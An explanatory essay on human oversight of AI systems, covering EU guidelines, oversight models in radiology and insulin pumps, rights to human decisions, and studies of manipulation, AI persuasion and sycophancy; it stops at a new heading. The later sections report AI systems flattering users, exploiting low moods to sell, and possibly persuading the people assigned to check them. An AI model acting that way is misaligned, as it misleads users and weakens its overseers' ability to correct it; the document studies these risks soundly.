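# Human oversight and the division of work between people and AI systems

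## What does it mean to keep people in charge of AI systems?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people deliberately monitor an AI system while it is in use and can intervene to reduce harm. It is part of a wider demand in AI ethics and law that AI systems should strengthen people rather than subordinate or manipulate them, and that the division of work between people and machines should leave people real choices. Automation researchers encountered much the same problem decades ago in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It now arises wherever an AI system helps to diagnose a patient, rank job applicants or direct aircraft, and the EU AI Act has made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty.

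A common European reference for the demand to keep people in charge is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). According to Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to write the guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. The group released a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines have no legal force, and the group had already said in the draft that they were neither an official Commission document nor binding.

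The part that matters here is a short passage headed *Respect for human autonomy*. It begins with the idea that people who deal with AI systems must keep full self-determination over themselves and be able to take part in democratic life. The experts then make four demands, one to a sentence:

1. AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd" people.
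2. Designers should build them to extend people's skills, whether cognitive, social or cultural.
3. The division of functions between people and AI systems should "leave meaningful opportunity for human choice".
4. People should have oversight of the work that the systems do.

The reasoning behind the passage is easier to follow in the 2018 draft, where the AI HLEG started from human dignity. The group reasoned that if every person has worth simply by being human, each should be free to make choices about their own life, and that informed consent helps make this freedom work in practice. It took autonomy and three of its other four principles from a list that two philosophers first drew up for medicine.

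### A hospital example

A medical case also makes the four demands easier to tell apart. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and can move suspicious scans up the queue. A radiologist then reads the images with the tool's marks in view, writes the report and signs it. She may accept the tool's output, ignore it or override it. A senior radiologist audits the results, typically every week or month, and looks for patterns that no single scan would reveal, such as a higher error rate in one group of patients. She can restrict or suspend the tool's use. The third person is the patient, who may suffer serious harm from a missed or late diagnosis, or unnecessary treatment after a false alarm.

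The first demand is about how the system influences the person using it. A tool whose interface pushed the radiologist to agree, or hid doubtful cases from her, would violate this demand even if every diagnosis were correct. The word "unjustifiably" allows for situations in which a person may rightly have to follow a machine, but the experts don't list them in the passage.

The second demand concerns skill. The tool might make the radiologist better at spotting small bleeds, or it might do the looking for her. *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, offers a hopeful version of this demand. It argues against the picture of autonomous machines that relieve people of their roles, and envisions technology that gives people more control as automation increases. That is a goal for designers, and someone still has to test in each case whether control and automation increase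 together. Better performance also doesn't guarantee people a choice. A hospital could install a tool that makes its radiologists more accurate and then instruct them to sign every report in which the tool's score passes a threshold. It would meet the second demand but fail the third, because the radiologists would have no choice about those reports.

Dividing work well is different from overseeing a system, although the original passage joins the third demand to the fourth with the words "This means", as though a good division of work already amounted to oversight. A radiologist who reads every scan without looking at the tool has all the choice she could want, but she oversees nothing. A safety officer can oversee the tool by watching its error rates on a dashboard, without making any diagnoses. A hospital divides the work largely before the system runs and oversees the system while it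 is running.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The expert group turned its principles into seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". In July 2020 it added a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves. The European Commission's summary of the first requirement names three approaches to oversight, and those names are still in use.

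When a human is in the loop, they take part in each decision before it takes effect. The radiologist is in the loop for diagnosis because no report goes out until she signs it.

With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, in which a sensor measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the background flow of insulin without anyone approving each change, often while the user sleeps. An alarm sounds and grows louder if glucose moves towards a dangerous level, and the user can suspend the automation at any time and go back to manual control.

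With a human in command, people decide whether, when and how to use a system. In the radiology case, a governance committee does this when it limits the tool to certain groups of patients, which its members can do without looking at any scans.

These labels fit individual functions better than whole devices. The insulin pump delivers background insulin by itself, but its user has to start the mealtime doses, so the same person is on the loop for one function and in the loop for the other. With the head-scan tool, the radiologist takes part in every diagnosis, but if the tool reorders the queue automatically, that decision has taken effect before she opens the first scan. A patient whose bleed the tool failed to flag may then wait longer. A hospital that advertises "a human in the loop" may therefore be describing how scans are diagnosed but not how they are prioritized.

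The vocabulary also has a more basic limit. It describes a person's position but not whether she is useful there. For example, a radiologist who signs each report after a two-second glance still counts as being in the loop.

### What counts as oversight, and when it succeeds

*Keeping an Eye on AI* tries to supply what the loop vocabulary lacks. Its twenty authors, from fields that include computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, developed the ideas at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025 and released the paper as a preprint in March 2026. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law gives them reason to. Oversight is effective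 to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

In this definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong flag has helped, but she is not an overseer. Gaube and colleagues also expect oversight to spread across several people and timescales. The radiologist corrects single outputs in real time; the senior radiologist and the clinical safety officers review results in bulk and can have the system retrained or redesigned; compliance officers and regulators enforce rules and contracts. Intervening can therefore mean anything from changing one report to taking the tool out of service. Whoever intervenes must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough power over the system to change it.

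"Sufficient" is the least precise word because it doesn't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. That limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, a hospital board or a profession's own standards, and a stricter limit could make the same arrangement inadequate.

Gaube and colleagues set out three standards for reducing harm, each harder to meet than the last. The lowest is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. For example, the images might never arrive at a radiology tool's server, or a scan might be blurred because the patient moved. The radiologist then has to know that the tool can't help with this scan and carry on without it, which she can do only if she has kept track of the situation.

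Error detection is harder because the tool has produced an answer that looks like any other. It may have marked a harmless calcification as blood, or given a real bleed a low score. The radiologist must notice the error and decide whether to override the tool. Her success depends on how visible the error is, how able she is, and whether she can intervene in a way that would help.

The highest standard is synergy, in which the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone. It requires appropriate reliance: the overseer rejects the system's output when it is wrong and accepts it when it is right. Rejecting correct output can cancel the benefit of catching errors. Suppose a tool must label each of 100 scans "bleed" or "no bleed" and gets 10 wrong. The radiologist catches 6 of those errors but also overrides 8 correct answers. The final reports then contain 12 errors, the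 4 she missed and the 8 she introduced, where the tool alone would have made 10. In general, if the tool makes *E* errors and the overseer corrects *c* of them but spoils *w* right answers, the pair makes *E* − *c* + *w* errors. The pair therefore beats the tool only when *c* is greater than *w*.

By the standard of error detection, this radiologist did fairly well, catching 6 out of 10 errors. Suppose she would have made 15 errors without the tool. With it she made 12, an improvement that researchers call augmentation. But there is no synergy, because the hospital would have had fewer errors if it had used the tool alone. This comparison treats all errors as equal, though a missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm, and a hospital might gladly accept some extra false alarms to avoid missing a bleed. An overseer can be a source of risk as well as a check on it, and synergy is the only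 one of the three standards that counts her mistakes against her.

The 2026 definition is narrower than the 2019 passage and covers only the fourth of its four demands. An arrangement in which radiologists confirm the tool's output under close supervision might count as effective oversight because it reduces harm, even if it wears away their skills and leaves them almost nothing to decide. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control also require that people can rightly answer for what the system does. This is not a flaw in the definition, which was written for managing risk in high-stakes uses, but showing that oversight is effective in this sense does not show that people are in charge.

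### Who is in charge, and of what?

A phrase like "keeping people in charge" doesn't specify which people. The autonomy passage is about people who interact with AI systems, but the patient in the scanner doesn't interact with the tool and may not know that the hospital has one.

The radiologist is the user, the person who works with the tool's output. The senior radiologist is an overseer, someone whose job includes monitoring the system and stepping in. The patient is the affected person, and the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The public includes everyone who may one day need a head scan, and regulators act on its behalf. Gaube and colleagues point out that one person can fill more than one of these roles. The radiologist is also an overseer whenever she corrects the tool or reports a pattern of errors. With the insulin pump, an adult with diabetes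 is usually the user, the overseer and the affected person all at once, so more control over the pump gives her more control over her own body and daily life.

In the hospital, a gain for one party can be a loss for another. When the governance committee limits the tool to certain patients, it strengthens human control of the system, but it also takes away an aid that some radiologists may have wanted to keep and that some of the excluded patients might have chosen. The radiologist's freedom to ignore the tool is a safeguard against its errors, but it also means that someone else decides for a patient who would have liked a second reading by machine. Management can keep firm control of how the hospital uses AI and still set targets that reward radiologists for accepting its output quickly, in which case the right to override it means little in practice. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring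 exchanges between users and AI systems in healthcare may also reduce privacy, because somebody has to look at what patients disclosed.

In its draft, the AI HLEG acknowledged that its principles can conflict in this way when considered from the individual's point of view and then from society's, and that there is no set way to resolve such conflicts. It recommended going back to the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and having an ethics expert available during design and use. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital's committee or its radiologist should make the final decision.

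The arrangement may also harm the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift the blame for a failure from themselves or the system's designers to the person assigned to watch the system. Adding a second overseer does not always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. The same could happen to the radiologist and her senior colleague if each relies on the other to catch her mistakes, and a monthly audit may find an error weeks too late to help the patient.

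## Why should people keep the choice, and when is it a real one?

If the head-scan tool were more accurate than the radiologist, some patients would come to harm because the hospital let her overrule it. Anyone who wants people to keep the choice needs to justify that harm.

### The record of human judgment

Researchers have been comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as age and earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed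 on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. Once later critics had corrected an error in one study, the formulas did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Grove and Meehl later reported an analysis of 136 studies, on matters from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A method counted as clearly better if its lead was at least equivalent to 60% correct predictions against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had information that the formula lacked. The 8 studies in which the experts did better had nothing obvious in common,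 so they don't identify a field in which experts can expect to beat a formula.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of that analysis, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. That is modest, but a formula usually costs less than an expert, so an organisation has some reason to use the formula even when the two are equally accurate.

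Most of those formulas were far simpler than present AI systems, so we can't use the old studies to judge how a radiologist compares with a tool bought this year. There is newer evidence that AI systems beat experts on some well-defined tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 test in which a Microsoft-affiliated team's system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, though, and the physicians were generalists who couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, so the gap would probably be smaller in a working hospital.

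Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI aids for bail and sentencing and concluded that the aids had little or no effect on judges' decisions. The case for letting a machine decide is strongest where people would otherwise ignore good advice.

### A right to a good machine decision

European data protection law gives people a limited right to avoid purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq looks for a principle that would justify such a right. He considers only decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data, such as welfare claims and bail. He examines accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasoning and the effects on society at large, and argues that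 none of these supports a general right to a human decision.

Part of his case concerns what happens when officials can overrule a formula. Studies found that probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. When the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. The guidelines were a simple set of rules, not AI, and a difference between two judges' sentences doesn't show which judge was wrong. Still, these results count against the assumption that a human check can only help.

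Huq suggests that people might instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not depend on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. Industry standards are a weak test, since a whole industry can perform badly. Huq also says that others still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents his proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

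Huq also doesn't think that machines can settle questions with an ethical component, or questions with no measurable outcome to predict. The clinical-statistical studies don't cover questions of the second kind either, because researchers could score the two methods only by checking them against an outcome such as a new offence or an exam grade. It's unclear what "more accurate" would mean when nobody can say what the right answer was.

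### Running one's own life

Suppose an AI system could predict better than a patient which of two treatments would leave her more satisfied in five years. She would have good reason to consult it, but neither the system nor the hospital would gain the authority to choose for her, because making such decisions is part of what makes her life her own. She might prefer a treatment with a lower chance of success because it would leave her able to play the violin, and an accurate survival estimate doesn't determine how much that should matter to her.

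This argument therefore holds even when an AI is more accurate, and it supports letting a person decide, not just giving them an explanation. But it applies only to people's decisions about their own lives, so it doesn't support a judge who wants to keep her discretion over bail or a radiologist who would rather read scans unaided. The judge isn't running her own life when she sends someone else to jail. She may value her professional independence, but a defendant has no duty to accept a worse decision for its sake. The phrase "human choice" covers both a patient's choice about her own body and an official's choice about a stranger, which obscures this difference.

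People can also use their freedom to hand decisions over. Someone who lets an insulin pump adjust her dose overnight has made a choice about how to live. It remains her choice as long as she understands what she has handed over and can take it back.

### Justice in the individual case

When one person decides about another, the affected person has the most important claims, including a claim to have her case judged on its merits. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) calls this individual justice, which means assessing a case without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can provide it.

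Imagine two people claiming unemployment benefit who have both missed a compulsory appointment. One overslept and the other was at her father's funeral. If the form has no box for a funeral, a standard predictive model will treat the two claims identically. The agency can add a box, but that won't help the next claimant whose excuse nobody foresaw. More boxes create smaller groups, but the model still treats each claimant as a member of a group. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas law has historically drawn its credibility from close attention to the individual.

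Meehl gave a famous example of when to abandon a formula. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick to the formula. But people tend to see such exceptions where there are none, which may be why the probation officers' overrides did more harm than good.

Huq adds that human officials generalise too, and that a machine can have access to individual evidence. He sees no obvious objection to using statistics about a population to predict what someone will do, but he thinks blaming a person for something in the past is different. His example is a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue now and will usually be right, while a friend who walks past can see that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend's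 belief would have changed but the owner's wouldn't. A court that convicted people on statistics alone would be in the owner's position. Its verdicts wouldn't depend on what the defendants had done, so the threat of punishment would give nobody a reason to obey the law.

Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, so its loss gives the individual no ground for complaint. That seems too quick, because people who can stay out of prison by obeying the law have a great deal to lose if obeying it no longer keeps them out. But they need a decision based on evidence about their own conduct, and a human who relied on a statistical profile would fail them just as badly as a machine that did.

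Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that in a structurally unjust society, algorithmic systems on their own don't have a fine enough model of which cases are relevantly alike. Greater average accuracy doesn't remove this problem either. Two defendants, for example, may have the same number of arrests because one committed more crimes and the other lived where the police made more stops.

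The argument from individual justice therefore still applies even if the machine is right more often than officials are. It requires a person with the power to overrule the machine, because an explanation alone would not help the claimant at the funeral. But that person could hear appeals rather than decide every case from the start. Human judgment also adds little where the law already fixes which facts are relevant, as with a speed limit. Binns warns that distributing human judgment unevenly can itself be unfair. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human treatment that elites receive while everyone else gets automated treatment, and gives examples from legal services and content moderation.

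### Reasons, and the chance to answer them

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq takes the case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and considers it perhaps the most powerful example on the other side.

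A duty to give reasons would have helped Taylor because she could have shown that the reason was false. Huq objects that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's designers have already built their reasons into it. But a designer's reasons explain why the system checks criminal records, while Taylor needed to know which record had counted against her.

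This need remains even when accuracy improves. A system that decides 100,000 claims and gets 99% of them right still makes 1,000 mistakes, and the people affected may be the only ones who can spot them. They need an explanation and someone who will listen, which is much less than having a human decide every case. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems.

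Huq is sceptical even of appeals, because undeserving people will appeal too and reviewers make mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an agency's system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of the people wrongly refused appeal, as do 160 who were correctly refused. If reviewers decide 80% of the appeals in each group correctly, they will reverse 32 wrongful refusals but wrongly grant 32 other claims. The total number of errors will still be 50, made up of 18 wrongful refusals and 32 wrongful grants.

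The appeals left the total number of errors unchanged, but they cut the number of people who wrongly go without support from 50 to 18. A society might gladly accept 32 undeserved grants in exchange. In a bail case the balance could be different, because wrongly releasing someone may lead to a violent crime. Whether an appeal is worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is and on who appeals. Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals more than the merits of the case do. He would rather audit and repair the system, which could prevent the same mistake in thousands of other cases. An agency can do both, and appeals may help it decide where to look for mistakes.

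Requiring a person to sign a decision doesn't guarantee that a person worked out the reasons for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a decision, which a human referee would then review. A referee who agreed would only have to sign, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Those investigations could uncover faults in the tool, but they would also give a busy referee a reason to agree. The referee would officially decide the claim, but the reasons in the ruling might be entirely the tool's.

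### Dignity

Many people feel that being judged by a machine is degrading, however accurate the machine is. Huq distrusts arguments from dignity because "dignity" has so many meanings; one survey found five in the opinions of the US Supreme Court alone. He also doubts that human deciders show people more respect than machines do. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a hurried stranger who dislikes her, and she might find a machine less humiliating.

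Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to improve on them. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair objection to the accuracy argument, but it doesn't show that a rushed official will weigh those considerations.

People differ in what they find humiliating, so dignity is a better reason to offer a human hearing to people affected by a decision than to impose one on them. Criminal punishment may be an exception. A court that convicts someone also condemns him on behalf of a community, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that, even if it never got the facts wrong.

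### Democratic legitimacy

A public authority needs the right to make its decisions as well as the ability to make them correctly. In a democracy, this right comes from laws that citizens can change and officials they can hold to account. When a machine makes decisions, somebody has to specify the target in advance. Before a bail tool can sort defendants, for example, someone must decide how many harmless people a court may detain to prevent one violent crime. Someone must also choose what equal treatment of racial groups means, because in most cases it is mathematically impossible to equalise all the common measures of error at once. These are political decisions, and if a software company makes them without anyone else noticing, the public has lost control of them, however accurate the tool is.

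This argument supports having a human in command. A legislature or agency should set the targets openly and be able to withdraw the system, but it doesn't follow that a person must take part in each decision. Huq does see some benefits in human deciders, since judges can adapt open-ended legal terms to new circumstances, and a state that needs a person for every drone strike may carry out fewer of them. But he thinks other institutions could often provide the same benefits, and individuals who exercise a right one by one are badly placed to curb the power of a state or a large company. His point about individual rights is convincing, but it isn't a reason for a government to remove its judges.

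### When a choice is real

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with much of Huq's criticism and concludes that the right has failed on all counts, but he wants the law to foster human agency in other ways. Giving people a formal choice isn't enough for that. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, which requires three things: the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation.

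Raz illustrated the need for adequate options with two imaginary people. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food and will stay for the rest of his life. He can choose when to eat and sleep, but none of his choices matter much. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. All her choices matter enormously, but she can think only about staying alive. Although both make choices all day, neither has an adequate range of options.

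Suppose the hospital with the head-scan tool lets patients refuse it. A woman with persistent headaches doesn't want AI involved in reading her scan, and the hospital tells her that a reading by a radiologist alone will take three weeks.

To make use of her mental abilities, she would need to know roughly how often radiologists miss a bleed with and without the tool, and how dangerous a three-week delay would be for someone with her symptoms. She learns none of this from a form that reads "AI may be used in your care." If she is confused or in severe pain, she may be unable to weigh the information even if she has it.

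Whether her options are adequate depends on how much the delay could harm her. If this is a routine follow-up and her doctor expects no harm from waiting, three weeks is a nuisance she can weigh against her objection to the tool. If she may have a bleed, she is closer to the woman on the island, because the danger overrides everything else she cares about. No sensible patient could then use the right to refuse. To make that right real, the hospital would need to provide a radiologist's reading within a medically safe time, at least in urgent cases.

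The hospital might answer that patients waited three weeks before it bought the tool, so the patient has lost nothing. That affects whether the hospital is to blame, but it doesn't make a dangerous wait adequate. The answer also fails if patients used to wait two days and the hospital cut its staff once the tool arrived, because the hospital would then have caused the shortage that makes patients who refuse the tool wait so long.

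The reason for the wait also affects her independence. Some delay can be fair, because reading a scan without the tool may take more of a radiologist's time, which other patients also need. But if the hospital sends everyone who refuses to the back of the queue to discourage refusals, the same three-week wait is a penalty, and the hospital is using the threat of it to get her consent. Staff could also undermine her independence through manipulation, for example by exaggerating the risks of a human reading.

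Even a well-designed right of refusal has limits. If the tool moves other patients' suspicious scans up the queue, it will affect how long she waits whether or not it reads hers. And if a richer patient with the same headaches can pay a private radiologist to read her scan that afternoon, both women have the same right to refuse, but only the richer one can use it safely.

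## When does an AI system manipulate or subordinate people?

Raz's third condition for an autonomous life, independence, rules out manipulation, but people who accept that can still disagree about which influences are manipulative. Any AI system that gives advice will change what some of its users do, and often it should, so we need a way to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Three accounts of manipulation

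Suppose a woman uses an AI shopping assistant. The assistant can use how she types and when she is awake to estimate when she feels low, and the company's sales data show that people buy more when they feel low. Late on a bad evening, the assistant offers her a winter coat, and she buys it.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decision covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A shopper who doesn't know why an offer came when it did, for example, can't allow for its timing. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three scholars, cites news reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering such a tool.

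In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead argues that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The company uses the shopper's sadness to sell her a coat, even though feeling sad gives her no reason to own one.

In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless in the sense that they want a certain result and are indifferent to whether their method shows the other person good reasons. A company fits this description if it offers a shopper a coat when she is most likely to buy, without considering whether she needs one.

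All three accounts condemn the sale, but they disagree when the details change. If the company tells her openly that it times offers to her mood, the influence is no longer hidden, so it no longer fits the first definition. It still fits the other two, because knowing about a bad mood doesn't end it and the company still chooses the moment for its own benefit. Susser and other defenders of the first definition could reply that a notice she read in March doesn't make the influence visible to her in November.

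Now suppose the message contains only accurate and useful facts. The coat is half price, it fits the budget she set, and she can return it for free. She thinks it over and buys it. It's hard to say that the company bypassed her reason, unless her mood was bad enough to stop her thinking clearly. On Klenk's account, the offer is still manipulative if the assistant would have sent any other message that sold equally well. That seems to me too strict for ordinary selling, since she had everything she needed to choose well.

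The accounts also differ over influence that is meant to help. An assistant might secretly time its suggestion of a free exercise class to a user's mood, because its designers have evidence that exercise helps people at such moments. Klenk wouldn't call this manipulation, because the designers chose the method for a reason the user also has. On the first account, the answer depends on whether using a weak moment to help someone counts as exploiting it.

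The most important variation for AI is one in which nobody at the company thought about mood. The developers told the system to maximise sales, and it learned by trial and error to contact people late at night when they typed in a certain way. The words "targeting" and "exploiting" fit this case poorly because they suggest a plan, and nobody had one. Klenk's account covers it, because a team that optimises for sales without checking how the system achieves them is careless in his sense.

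### Nudges that learn

The company might say it only nudged her. In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some food has to go at eye level, so the cafeteria may as well choose an arrangement that leaves people better off "as judged by themselves", provided they can easily choose something else.

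The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a more powerful technique, in which software uses data about each person to rearrange her choices and keeps adjusting them as she responds. Everyone in the cafeteria sees the same shelf, so a customer who dislikes the arrangement can complain about it to others, but only the shopper sees her version of the shop. The defence of nudging is also much weaker here, because an assistant has to present products in some order but doesn't have to estimate the shopper's mood.

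*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an AI assistant can steer shoppers. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among people who used a search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. The figure was 26.8% with an AI assistant that only listed sponsored books first, and 61.2% when the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose them.

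The sponsored books had been chosen at random, so the assistant was promoting them for a reason unrelated to their merits. Secrecy mattered less than we might expect from the first account of manipulation. When the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Without the labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any steering. A law that only required labels could therefore leave most of the influence in place.

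The researchers also offered people a dollar for their book, and between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book. Once participants learned which titles had been sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion. Most of those who had kept their books still wanted them, so by Thaler and Sunstein's standard many had little to complain about, though the assistant may have shaped that judgment. Because the experiment used free books and didn't account for mood, we can't infer from it how well an assistant could sell an expensive coat to someone who was unhappy.

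### How persuasive are AI systems?

A doctor who explains to a patient why she should stop smoking is persuading her, which would not count as manipulation under any of the three accounts. But a system that is very good at persuasion could do more damage if someone used it to manipulate people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments involving 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

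The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points, and it lost that lead only when the researchers made it keep its messages as short as the debaters' and write them as slowly.

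In the fourth experiment, an AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control chat, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who didn't agree to such a conversation or who already know the persuader.

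The experiments don't show that the AI manipulated anyone. Its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong. Supplying information looks like an appeal to reason, but when someone has no time to check 37 claims, it's unclear whether the AI is engaging her reason or overwhelming it.

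These results are also a problem for Klenk's account. The debaters also earned more when they shifted participants' views further, so either they were manipulating participants for prize money or indifference to good reasons isn't enough for manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system could use its persuasive skill on the people assigned to check it, but they didn't test this.

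### Flattery

AI systems also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call the tendency to flatter users and endorse their views, whether or not those views are right, sycophancy. Developers can cause it unintentionally. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training a system on users' ratings can make it more sycophantic.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including the now outdated GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

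Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that didn't flatter them. The people who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, believing the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no clear difference.

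Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with other people. In another of their experiments, 500 people tried three AI systems, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over a neutral and a challenging one.

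Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reported more reassuring results. They gave 1,500 people a range of tasks, such as choosing investments and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the task with an AI before deciding, while others decided alone. The AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversations on average moved people slightly away from their initial leaning, and their answers became a little more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted the opposite effect on people's leanings.

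These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with franker advice, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice at all. Flattering advice can be worse than frank advice and still be better than none. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI even more sycophantic, the benefit weakened, which confirms part of this explanation. But a person deciding how to invest has less reason to want reassurance than someone who has just fallen out with her sister, so the investment result may not apply to personal quarrels.

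### When users hand over their judgment

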